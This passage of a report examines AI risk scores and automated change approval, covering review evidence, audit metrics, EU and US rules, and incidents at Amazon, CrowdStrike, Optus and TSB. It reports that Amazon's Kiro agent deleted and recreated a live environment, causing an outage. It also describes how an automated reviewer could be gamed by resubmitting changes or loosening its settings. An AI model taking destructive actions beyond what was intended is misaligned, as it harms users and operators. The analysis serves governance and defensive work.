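Evidence from a wider group is less reassuring. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites the DORA research programme's 2025 study of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, which associated greater use of AI with faster but less stable delivery. This result and that of He and colleagues could both be true, since the DORA result is a correlation from a survey, while He and colleagues had detailed records from one unusually favourable company.

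### How much time AI-written changes get

At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge or closure, and they received about 9% more human comments. The comparison adjusts for the author, the month and the size of the change. People therefore paid at least as much attention to AI-written work as to other work in the same month, even though comments became rarer across the company.

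The 20% refers to elapsed time, which includes meetings, lunch and nights. A reviewer who opens a change at 5 p.m. and approves it at 9 a.m. the next day adds 16 hours to the record, but may have spent only five minutes reading it. Elapsed time can also fall without anyone reviewing faster. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours before the rush, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more pull requests bypassed review with written human comments.

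Public code repositories show even less human review:

- Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% showed any human participation.
- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members.

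A missing record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the code. The owner of a small project may read an agent's code closely and merge it without writing anything. These projects also have no duty to separate the author from the approver, whereas a bank usually does.

When people do review AI-written code, the evidence is mixed on whether it takes more effort than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds.

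*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell over time in the repositories of 224 organisations, for AI-written and other changes alike. This may mean that reviewers are paying less attention to all changes. But the measure also falls when changes get longer and reviewers write the same number of comments on each. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

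Comments, rounds and elapsed hours are poor measures of the time a person spends reading. Some companies could measure that time directly. Meta's system for recommending reviewers already uses data on how long people spend looking at a colleague's changes in the review tool, according to Paraspatki and colleagues.

### What an organisation could log

**Override rate** is the share of recommendations that approvers go against. The organisation should calculate it separately for changes scored as risky and those scored as safe, because approving a risky change is a different decision from stopping one scored as safe. It should also record the outcome of each override. If the changes that approvers allow despite a warning fail as often as the score predicts, the approvers are adding little by overruling it.

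**Time per approval.** The log should count only the time the request is open on the approver's screen, and record whether the approver opened the attachments and test results. A median of four seconds for firewall changes would be hard to defend, but a long time is weak evidence of careful review, because the approver may have left the page open while answering email. If managers turn the measure into a target, more approvers will leave pages open. The measure is more useful for comparisons, such as whether the same approver spends less time on similar requests when they carry a low-risk label.

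**Catch rate on planted faults.** The organisation occasionally puts a request with a known fault into the normal queue and records whether the approver stops it. The system must prevent the change from taking effect even if the approver accepts it, as in Anthropic's trial. Past changes that caused incidents despite a low-risk score are good sources for these requests, provided someone alters the details so that nobody recognises them. Faults that are too obvious would overstate how well approvers catch real ones.

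Planted faults also need to be rare. If one request in five is a test, approvers will read more carefully than they normally do. Approvers should know that tests take place but not when. They will probably accept the tests more readily if managers use the results to improve the process rather than to punish individuals.

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If approvers catch 5 of 50 planted faults, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%. If they catch 20 of 200, the range narrows to about 7–15%. Hiding the risk label on a random half of the planted requests would also measure the label's effect. If the label reduced the catch rate from 28% to 10%, as in the earlier illustration, about 70 planted faults in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. A department with 35 approvers could run all 140 tests in a year by testing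 each approver once every three months.

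## What laws and standards require of the approver

An organisation that has measured how well its approvers catch faults still has to satisfy its regulators and auditors, whose rules vary by industry and country. Most of these rules predate AI risk scores. Nearly all require changes to be approved, but few require a person to approve them. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override a system's output, but only if it classes the system as high-risk, which probably excludes most change-risk models. The rules are clearer about who is accountable for the result, usually the organisation or its senior management.

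### Financial firms in the EU

EU DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses since January 2025. It is unrelated to the DORA research programme. Article 9 requires firms to have controls ensuring that all changes to their IT systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". This covers software, hardware and security settings, including the firewall rule for the new web application.

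Article 9 doesn't let a firm exempt low-risk changes from approval, but it also calls for an approach based on risk assessment, so the firm can vary how closely it checks them. The article doesn't specify that a person must approve each change, but it requires the appropriate managers to approve the change process itself.

Article 17 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 requires mechanisms to keep "the functions that approve changes" independent of the functions that request and implement them. If "functions" means departments, a developer's teammate may not be independent enough to approve her change, even though peer review meets the ordinary four-eyes rule. If it means roles in a particular change, the teammate qualifies as long as he neither requested nor implemented that change.

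An automated approver's independence depends on who controls it. If developers can adjust the threshold their own changes must meet, the approving function isn't independent of them, even if the program is separate from the code it checks. A European bank that wanted a system like Meta's RADAR would have a stronger case for independence if a risk team with no changes of its own awaiting approval set the thresholds.

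The approval tool is itself software, so Article 9 also applies to changes to the tool. If the bank relaxes its cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, it has to test, assess and approve that decision like any other change. In *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, Malta's financial supervisor, the MFSA, expects firms to assess the risks and controls of a planned change comprehensively, including for new technologies such as AI. A bank that retrained its model every day, as Kapel and colleagues did in their simulation, could hardly carry out a full review each time. It would more likely approve the retraining procedure once and limit how far the model's results may move before a person has to review them.

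Firms can make emergency changes before approving them, but must have procedures to document, reassess and approve them afterwards. Article 13 requires firms to define who specifies, approves, implements and reviews firewall rules. For systems that support critical or important functions, firms must also check at least every six months that the existing rules are adequate. This check is a chance to catch a rule that the approver should have refused, though a reviewer who relies on the same score may pass it again.

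Neither regulation expressly gives the approver the right to overrule a machine. The power to refuse seems implied, because approving a change requires being able to reject it. But a firm could meet the wording without giving the approver any time to use that power.

Article 5 of the EU's DORA gives the management body, usually the board of directors, "the ultimate responsibility for managing the financial entity's ICT risk". Its members must also keep their knowledge of that risk up to date. The firm remains fully responsible for the IT services it buys, including the score if it comes from a supplier.

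Directors answer for the approval process, including whether anyone tested the score and whether approvers had time to read the requests, but not for every firewall rule. The approver may still have to explain her decision to her employer. But if the board accepted a process in which one manager receives forty requests on a Friday afternoon, it will find it hard to blame her for the whole failure.

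### Other essential services

NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. EU DORA counts as the more specific law for financial firms. Article 20 of NIS2 requires member states to ensure that management bodies approve their organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation, which determines the extent of that liability.

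Article 20 concerns the measures as a whole, not individual changes. The directors of a hospital group would approve the policy under which software clears low-risk changes, but would never see the firewall request. The article also requires members of management bodies to have enough training to identify risks and assess how their organisation manages them. For directors who approve such a policy, the training ought to cover why accuracy is a poor measure of a change-risk model.

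### Whether a change-risk model is "high-risk" under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. The entry closest to change approval covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A change-risk model must meet two conditions to fall under this entry, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May.

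The entry applies only if the model's user passes a first test, which is that a member state has identified it as a critical organisation under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. For digital infrastructure, the candidates include cloud and data centre providers, internet exchange points, telecoms networks, and operators of the domain name system, which translates web names into network addresses. A bank's internal change-risk model would normally fail this test because the entry doesn't cover banking.

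The second test is that the model must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that could injure people or damage property. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, lists an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as covered by the entry, but not systems that manage trouble tickets or predict network load. The Act's introductory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also excludes systems used only for cybersecurity.

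A score for the firewall request would therefore fail the second test even at a critical cloud provider. The cybersecurity exclusion applies if the score's only purpose is to keep attackers out. If the score is also meant to prevent outages, it still fails because it protects the service rather than the building or the people in it.

The Commission's example of a warning system for power grids resembles a risk score more closely. The system predicts outages and alerts the control centre, where an operator can take precautions. The Commission places it outside the high-risk class because it is one precaution among several, doesn't act by itself, and wouldn't cause an outage if it raised a false alarm. An advisory risk score has the same features, but an automatic approver acts by itself and its mistakes can cause outages.

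But the examples aren't entirely consistent. One AI system that the same page lists as high-risk detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on matters such as grid stability or shutdown procedures. Another, which the page excludes, detects such anomalies for a human operator to check. Both systems inform a person, and the descriptions do little to help a supplier tell them apart.

These exclusions also don't fit well with the draft guidelines, under which human involvement doesn't affect whether a system falls within an Annex III use. A provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring someone to click "approve". Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system does a minor procedural or preparatory task, or improves work a person has already finished. By the same reasoning, removing the approver doesn't make a model high-risk if its purpose is unrelated to safety.

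The Act's definition of a safety component can be read more widely. It covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the summer's amendments clarified what a safety function is but kept the part about failure. Suppose a cloud provider lets AI approve changes to the software behind its fire alarms. A wrong approval could disable the alarms, so a regulator could argue that the AI's failure endangers people. The provider could reply that the AI only assesses software and that a separate alarm would still work. The draft guidelines count such a backup against classification.

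Most change-risk models are therefore probably not high-risk under this entry. The exceptions are most likely to be among automated gates for physical safety systems. This conclusion rests partly on draft guidelines, and the courts could read the Act differently.

A different entry in Annex III, covering AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, could apply to some models. ServiceNow's team success score and Meta's risk score both draw on people's past work, but using that record to assess a change doesn't by itself make a model an employee evaluation system. A supplier that marketed the same score for ranking individual engineers would have a much weaker case that its model isn't high-risk.

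None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by EU safety legislation. A change-risk model covered by Annex III would have to comply by the earlier date.

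### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

If a model is high-risk, its provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the system must enable those people to do:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system recommends decisions;
- interpret its output correctly;
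- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 14 names automation bias explicitly, which is unusual for a law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. Article 14 requires providers to help people "remain aware" of the bias, which is much less than preventing it. A provider could plausibly argue that a notice in the manual and a training session are enough, although warnings about an unreliable source did not help the cadets in the aircraft experiment tell good advice from bad. Article 14 also requires effective oversight in general, so a regulator could ask for more than a notice. Testing whether approvers catch planted faults would give the regulator better evidence of effective oversight than training records would.

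Article 14 requires people to confirm a system's outputs only for certain systems that identify individuals remotely from physical features such as their faces. At least two people must confirm those outputs, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A high-risk change gate could therefore work automatically if people could monitor it, reverse its decisions and stop it. Meta has a delay before landing automated changes, and it would matter whether a reviewer had a realistic chance to step in during that time.

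The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to give the oversight role to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. An approver without the standing to refuse a senior engineer's change would lack the authority, and one without time to open the attachments arguably lacks the support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to believe that normal use presents a risk under the Act, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

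This division of duties leaves neither the supplier nor the employer clearly responsible for automation bias. The supplier decides whether the screen shows the score before the approver has formed a view, and the employer decides how many requests the approver gets. After a mistake, each can blame the factor the other controls, even though the mistake may have required both. A contract could reduce the problem by requiring the supplier to state how many requests people handled when it tested the system with them, and how much time they had for each.

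Article 26 requires deployers who control the system's automatic logs to keep them for at least six months. Six months may be too short for security changes, because an unnecessary firewall opening can go unnoticed for much longer before an attacker uses it. Financial institutions under EU internal governance rules instead keep these logs as part of their financial services documentation. Following those rules also satisfies their duty to monitor the system.

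### Financial reporting controls in the United States

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of companies listed in the United States to assess each year whether internal control over financial reporting works. For larger companies, an outside auditor must also give its own opinion. The Act has no rule about IT changes, but they come within its scope because a faulty change to the accounting system can make the accounts wrong. An auditor would want to know who approved a new formula for recording revenue, but rarely who approved a new photograph on the company's careers page.

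The usual benchmark for these controls is the framework published by COSO, a group of American accounting and finance associations. It allows manual and automated controls, and calls for management to separate incompatible duties or use another control where separation isn't practical. A company therefore has some freedom in designing change approval, but it has to show that the design would prevent or detect a material error in the accounts and that the control worked during the year.

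Under AS 2201, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on internal control, auditors can rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they can verify that the control hasn't changed and if the controls over program changes and access are effective. This approach suits a fixed rule that blocks any change without a test result, but not a risk model that the company keeps retraining, because the auditor can't assume that this year's model behaves like last year's.

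Section 302 makes the chief executive and chief financial officer responsible for establishing and maintaining internal controls, and requires them to certify the company's reports. If they delegate approval of a change to a manager or a machine, they must still certify the reports themselves. Neither section requires a person to be able to overrule a risk score, but if approvers routinely accept wrong scores, the control may not work well enough for management to rely on it.

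### Security and payment standards

Three widely used standards address change approval more directly. NIST SP 800-53 is the catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies. PCI DSS covers organisations that handle payment card data, and ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for security management that organisations can be certified against.

| Standard | Before a change | Separation of duties |
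|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | CM-3: review the change, approve or disapprove it, and document the decision. CM-4: analyse its effect on security and privacy first. | AC-5: identify the duties that need separation and set access rights to match. |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Requirement 6.5.1: document the reason, security impact and approval by authorised parties; test the change; have a way back to a secure state. | Requirement 6.5.4: separate roles between production and pre-production systems. |
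| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Control 8.32: put changes through change management procedures. | Control 5.3: separate conflicting duties and areas of responsibility. |

The ISO standard leaves most of the design to the organisation. A company can let software approve some changes and still comply, if its procedures provide for this and it has dealt with conflicts between duties. The certificate shows that an auditor accepted the management system, but it gives little evidence of whether approvers catch faults.

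NIST's controls are more specific. CM-3 requires an explicit decision that takes the security and privacy analysis into account. For high-impact systems, an added control requires software to block a change until the designated approvals arrive and to highlight requests that have waited too long. A ServiceNow setting that approves a request on its due date would defeat this control by letting through overdue requests that should stay blocked. NIST is also adapting its catalogue to AI, and in August 2025 it proposed sets of controls tailored to uses that include predictive models and AI agents.

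PCI DSS requires "authorised parties" to approve changes, and applies the same process to changes in firewall configurations. An approver with no authority over card systems would not qualify. The requirement doesn't specify whether an authorised party can approve a class of changes in advance, so a company that relies on pre-approval needs to agree with its assessor that this is acceptable before the annual assessment.

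None of the three standards expressly requires that an approver be able to reject a machine's recommendation, though NIST's comes close by requiring someone to approve or disapprove changes. The organisation that adopts each standard is accountable for complying with it. A supplier's certificate for its risk-scoring product doesn't show that the customer's approvers use the product properly.

National cyber agencies have given more direct advice on industrial control systems, where a bad change can injure someone. In December 2025, the American and Australian agencies, with partners from several other countries, published principles for using AI in these systems. The principles call for human oversight and for safeguards that keep the plant safe if the AI fails. They aren't binding and don't cover most office IT.

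### Whether software can be the second approver

None of these laws and standards states outright whether software can be the second reviewer, so both readings rely on wording written mainly with people in mind.

Companies that use automatic approval act as if the rules require only a tested control. Meta does this when RADAR lands a person's change without a second person's approval, and ServiceNow sells settings that let customers do something similar. PCI DSS gives this interpretation some support. It requires a review of custom software before release, but the reviewer must be someone other than the author only if the review is manual. Supporters can also point to the AI Act's rule on biometric identification, which shows that lawmakers can explicitly require two people when they want to.

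The competing reading is that segregation of duties requires a second human. An optional NIST control called dual authorisation requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change, and makes both accountable for it. PCI DSS requires a second person for manual code reviews, which also need management's approval. Meta comes closer to this reading for financial-reporting code, which it keeps out of RADAR.

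The disagreement is partly about the second approver's purpose. If it is to catch honest mistakes, tested software may do better than a person, as Anthropic's classifier did against the testers in the company's trial. An organisation could reasonably accept software as the better reviewer for that task, provided it had tested both the software and human reviewers on its own changes.

Fraud is harder to deal with. The four-eyes rule is supposed to make a dishonest engineer persuade or deceive a second person, who may report her. Software can't take a bribe, but it usually doesn't become suspicious either. Suppose each version of a malicious change has an 11% chance of getting past an automated reviewer, and that the attempts are independent. An engineer who submits ten versions has about a 69% chance that at least one gets through:

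1 − 0.89^10 ≈ 0.69

The attempts would resemble one another, so the real chance could be lower, or it could be higher if the engineer learned from each refusal. RADAR reduces the problem by sending previously rejected work to a person, but this works only if the system recognises the work when the engineer resubmits it as a new change.

The engineer could also try to alter the automated reviewer. Even without changing the model, she might be able to relax its threshold, add her script to the approved list, or edit the list of files that require human review. The reviewer is an independent check only if other people control the model and these settings, and if changes to them do not go through the same automated approval. Otherwise she could get her own change approved by first loosening the settings and then submitting it.

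An auditor can learn a lot from one well-chosen test of a fixed rule, such as a block on all firewall requests that open a database to the internet, because the rule will treat an identical request the same way tomorrow. A language model may treat it differently. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 5% of a certain kind of fault, an auditor would have to plant 59 such faults and see the model catch every one. For a limit of 1%, the auditor would have to plant 299. A new model version could make the results obsolete.

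Approving a class of changes in advance is a middle course. A person reviews a type of change, such as adding an address to an existing low-risk rule, and approves it within set limits. Software then checks that each request stays within those limits. Standard changes already work this way, and the organisation can show the auditor a human decision. The case for counting this as human approval is strongest when the limits are precise. If a language model decides whether a change counts as "low risk", the person has approved a judgement that the model will make later, which is hard to call a human decision about the change.

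The cautious course is to have an independent person approve any change that could alter a company's financial accounts or expose payment card data, and to agree any exceptions with the auditor or assessor beforehand. A tested automated approver is easy to defend for a low-risk system, such as a company's internal lunch menu. Most changes fall between these two cases, and the case for letting software approve them depends on who controls the tool, how it performed in tests, and how much damage a missed fault could do.

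### What an approval record needs

An auditor who reviews a failed change months later has to work out what the approver knew at the time. The table lists what the rules call for, along with additions that matter when a machine advised the approver or made the decision.

| What to record | Why an auditor needs it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope, timing and expected result | To compare the approved change with the one that happened | Article 17, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 |
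| Tests, security impact and plan for undoing the change | To see which risks the organisation knew about | Article 17; PCI DSS 6.5.1 |
| Who requested, approved and implemented it | To check segregation of duties | Needed to show independence under Article 17 |
| Whether a person or software gave the approval | To avoid attributing a rule's decision to a person | Supported by the identity and access rules in Articles 20 and 21 |
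| Score, explanation and warnings as shown on the screen | To see what may have influenced the approver | Good practice when AI advises |
| Model version, threshold and inputs at the time | To reproduce or question the recommendation | Good practice when AI advises |
| Approval policy applied, and who approved that policy | To trace an automatic decision back to people | Good practice when software decides |
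| Attachments opened, overrides and the reasons for them | To judge whether the approver checked the evidence | Good practice when AI advises |
| Final outcome and any linked incident | To test the model and the approver later | Article 9 of EU DORA requires verification; the incident link is good practice |

A change record can easily name the wrong approver when software can approve on a user's behalf, as ServiceNow's can. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 requires financial firms to identify people and systems uniquely, limit shared accounts, and make users identifiable for the actions they perform. It would be safer for the record to list the software's own account as the approver, along with the policy it applied and the person who answers for that policy.

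The software should also save the recommendation as displayed. If the ticket only links to a live score, the number may change after the approval. Suppose the firewall request scored 22 out of 100 on Friday, and a similar change caused an incident on Saturday. By Monday, the page might show 71, and the approver would appear to have ignored a warning she never received. A later recalculation could also hide a real warning.

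Article 12 of the delegated regulation requires firms to log change management events, protect the logs against tampering and synchronise their systems' clocks to a reliable source. Without a common clock, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the approver opened the scan results before or after clicking "approve".

A useful record for the firewall request might read as follows. The web team asked to open one port on one address to the public until 31 March. Version 4.2 of the risk model scored the request 22, below the threshold of 30, and found three similar changes, none of which had caused an incident. The approver opened the scan results and the list of addresses at 14:06, noticed that the rule covered 200 addresses, and returned the request. The team corrected it, and she approved the new version at 15:20. A member of the firewall team made the change at 19:00 and confirmed that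 only the intended address was reachable.

This record would let an auditor see that the approver found the fault despite the low score. If she had approved the first version, it would show whether she had opened the list of addresses, but not whether she had read it carefully.

Firms also have to decide how long to keep these records. Article 12 lets a financial firm set the period based on its business and security needs, its risk assessment and the purpose of the log. NIST's CM-3 also leaves the period to the organisation. For a firewall rule, it makes sense to keep the approval record while the rule is active and for some time afterwards, because without it nobody could explain why the port was open.

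## Failed changes and who was held to account

A good approval record shows what the approver saw, but people still have to decide who is accountable for a failed change. Four well-documented failures, at Amazon, CrowdStrike, Optus and TSB, show how companies and regulators have decided this. An AI agent made the change only at Amazon. CrowdStrike relied on conventional software to check its update, while people rated the risk at Optus and gave the assurance of readiness at TSB. No approver in these cases is known to have accepted a wrong AI risk score, so the cases apply to AI recommendations only by analogy.

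### Amazon: an AI agent with too much access

Kiro is Amazon's AI coding agent, which can make changes to live systems. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an Amazon spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, and that users configure what it may do. It also normally needs sign-off from two people before it can push a change, according to a Verge article in AI Incident Database's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026). These permissions were the check, and the published accounts mention no risk score or verdict on the change itself.

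In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud, went down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro had the same permissions as its operator, which a human error had made broader than expected. It is not publicly known whether anyone approved Kiro's action.

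Amazon replied publicly, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the outage as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the error, but pointed out that an AI agent had made it.

Both sides accept that the access was too broad, and narrower access would have stopped an engineer as well as Kiro. They disagree about whether Kiro's choice was also a cause. Such an outage can happen without AI, as Amazon argues, but AI may still have contributed to this one, because an engineer with the same access might have chosen a smaller repair. Settling the question would take figures on how often engineers and Kiro each delete a live environment to fix a fault.

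Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer its own explanation. The employees may also have had reasons to prefer theirs, since Gizmodo reports that engineers disliked being steered towards Kiro and away from rival tools.

Amazon has not announced a penalty for anyone. It says it has added "numerous safeguards", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, but it has not published its internal report. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would have senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. It is unclear how widely Amazon has applied this rule. Such a rule adds a person who can refuse a change, but it would not have stopped an agent whose access let it act without sign-off.

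Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that people often approve an agent's work at the wrong level. An engineer asks for a repair, the agent asks for permission to run single commands, and nobody approves the outcome. An engineer who had approved every command would still not have agreed to a 13-hour outage. Huang has no inside information about what the engineer asked for, but the argument fits how people use Claude Code, where they reject plans far more often than single commands. Huang also notes that Amazon had set an 80% target for engineers' use of its AI coding tool. If the operator was under pressure to use Kiro, calling the outage "user error" leaves out a decision by managers.

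### CrowdStrike: an automated validator that passed a faulty update

CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers. The company regularly sends it new descriptions of suspicious behaviour to look for, without changing the program itself. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these descriptions are separate from the AI in the product. A conventional program called the Content Validator checks each description before release.

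The validator used a definition that listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every description accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a description that required a specific value there. The validator passed it because its definition included a 21st input. The software then tried to read an item beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

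None of the report's six findings identifies a person who approved the update. CrowdStrike had tested this type of description when it was new, but it didn't run each later description in the program that would interpret it. It also didn't release the update to a small group of computers first. CrowdStrike therefore relied on the validator, the earlier tests and the success of several previous updates when it decided to release this one.

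The validator relied on the definition, and the tests used a description that accepted anything in the 21st field, so neither compared the definition with what the software supplied. Running the new description on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have exposed the fault. The previous successes added little evidence because they had never used the 21st field. Similarly, a risk score's record on routine changes is weak evidence about an unusual one.

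Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, and the outage seriously disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike's report attributes the crash to the mismatch, along with a missing safety check in the software and a missing test. It does not blame any employee.

The repairs also deal with software and process. CrowdStrike made its build tools verify the number of inputs, added the missing safety check, and required a test of every new description. It now releases updates in stages, monitoring each group of computers before moving to a larger one. Customers can choose when and where they receive updates. Staged release is the most general of these repairs because it limits the damage from a fault that every check has missed.

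### Optus: a firewall upgrade rated "no impact"

Optus, an Australian telecoms company, had engineers from its contractor Nokia upgrade 18 firewalls in 2025. The first 15 upgrades went well, but the 16th blocked calls to 000, Australia's emergency number. Optus's board commissioned an independent review by Kerry Schott, which TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* describes in detail.

Nokia rated the change as urgent and "no impact", and the equipment inventory listed the firewall as low risk. Because of these ratings, the change skipped a deeper engineering review and didn't go to the senior change advisory board (CAB). The published accounts attribute the ratings to people and don't mention AI.

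The "no impact" rating may have been right for six earlier upgrades of the same kind of firewall, which went ahead without isolating it from the network. This time, an Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution". That was safe only if someone first diverted the traffic passing through it. If Nokia reused its usual rating for this type of change, the rating did not account for the isolation.

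An AI score could have repeated the mistake in the inventory, because a model that takes a system's importance from the company's own records, as SENTRY does, would also have started from "low risk".

Several people had a chance to stop the change. The Optus engineer checked the plan with a colleague and approved it on 15 September. In its request, Optus told Nokia to lock the gateway through which the calls passed, but didn't clearly tell it to divert traffic. Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include the diversion, and three peer reviews failed to catch the error. Nokia then told Optus that the work would go ahead that night. Optus didn't reply, which had the same effect as approving the work, as not replying can under ServiceNow's due-date setting.

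Because the reviewers missed the fault, it is also uncertain whether the CAB would have caught it. The reviewers may all have read the same document, which listed the procedure's steps but didn't show that one was missing. A board with the same document and less technical knowledge could easily have approved the upgrade, though a member who asked why it differed from the last six might have found the problem.

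Nokia's engineers locked the gateway soon after midnight on 18 September. Ordinary calls connected by another route, but only 150 of 605 calls to 000 got through. An alert fired within minutes, but Nokia dismissed it as a side effect of the planned work. Optus asked whether a second alert was related, but nobody investigated further. Five customers told Optus that they couldn't reach 000, but the call centre didn't pass on their reports. Optus tested the emergency line only after the ambulance service in South Australia contacted it at 1:31 p.m. The outage lasted almost 14 hours. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) links the outage to two deaths.

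Schott counted at least ten mistakes at Optus and Nokia and attributed them to a lack of care and discipline. The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that she also faulted Optus for giving Nokia incorrect instructions, but advised against removing Optus's chief executive. Information Age reported that, on the day Optus released the review, its chairman announced financial penalties and "termination in appropriate cases" for staff the company held accountable.

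The company may pay far more than its employees. In July 2026, Australia's communications regulator took Optus to the Federal Court over 1,005 alleged breaches of the emergency call rules, according to The Business Times' *Australian regulator commences court proceedings against Singtel’s Optus* (2026). If the court finds that Optus broke the rules, the penalty could be up to A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total.

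Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), written by a software engineer, criticises the review for listing mistakes without examining why they made sense to the people who made them. The review doesn't explain why Nokia chose the old procedure or how someone arrived at "no impact". It even lists as a mistake the work of an engineer who correctly carried out the procedure that others had chosen and reviewed. The blog goes too far in claiming that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow the process, because some engineers had missed meetings where they were supposed to assess the work. But its main criticism holds, because if Optus dismisses the person who chose "no impact" without learning why, the next person may choose it for the same reason.

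In May 2026, Optus accepted "full accountability" and reported progress on Schott's 21 recommendations (Optus, 2026). It had expanded automated test calls to 000, set up a team to monitor the service at all hours, and given call centre staff a direct way to reach that team. These steps should help Optus notice a failure sooner, but they don't address how a dangerous change gets a "no impact" rating, though other parts of the programme may.

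### TSB: an executive who relied on a supplier's letter

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, the IT arm of TSB's new owner, Sabadell, built the platform with 85 subcontractors. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes how TSB satisfied itself that SABIS was ready. TSB relied on a supplier's assurance much as an approver relies on a supplier's model, although the case involved no AI or risk score.

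On 5 April, SABIS wrote to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, that it felt "comfortable" about being ready. The day before, it had asked four critical subcontractors for written confirmation, and three had replied. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its option of staying on a copy of the old platform. The confirmations partly described what the companies expected to be true by the time of the move, and most listed unfinished tasks or tests.

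Abarca then gave the board a written statement that SABIS was prepared, ending "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He hadn't checked whether SABIS had critically assessed its subcontractors' replies. The board's papers included his statement but not SABIS's letter, so the directors, who were also considering a 972-page memorandum, could not see how much of the confirmation was expectation. They had a short conclusion in place of the evidence and its caveats, as approvers do when they see only a single risk score.

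The board considered the memorandum on 18 April and gave a subcommittee the power to authorise a team of executives to begin the migration. The data moved successfully over the weekend of 20–22 April, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch systems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and all 550 branches. Going back to the old platform was practically impossible, and TSB took about eight months to resolve the disruption fully.

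Two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million in December 2022, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023). In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, fined Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £116,600, or 15% of his annual income, and reduced this to £81,620 because he settled early. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) calls it the regulator's first enforcement action under its conduct rules for senior managers.

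Abarca broke the rule because he failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. Services that TSB had moved early had already run into trouble, yet he didn't have the bank formally reassess whether SABIS could cope with the rest. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB, and Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined the bank, but the regulator applies the same outsourcing rules to suppliers inside a group as to any others. It didn't find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it credited him with an important part in postponing the move in 2017.

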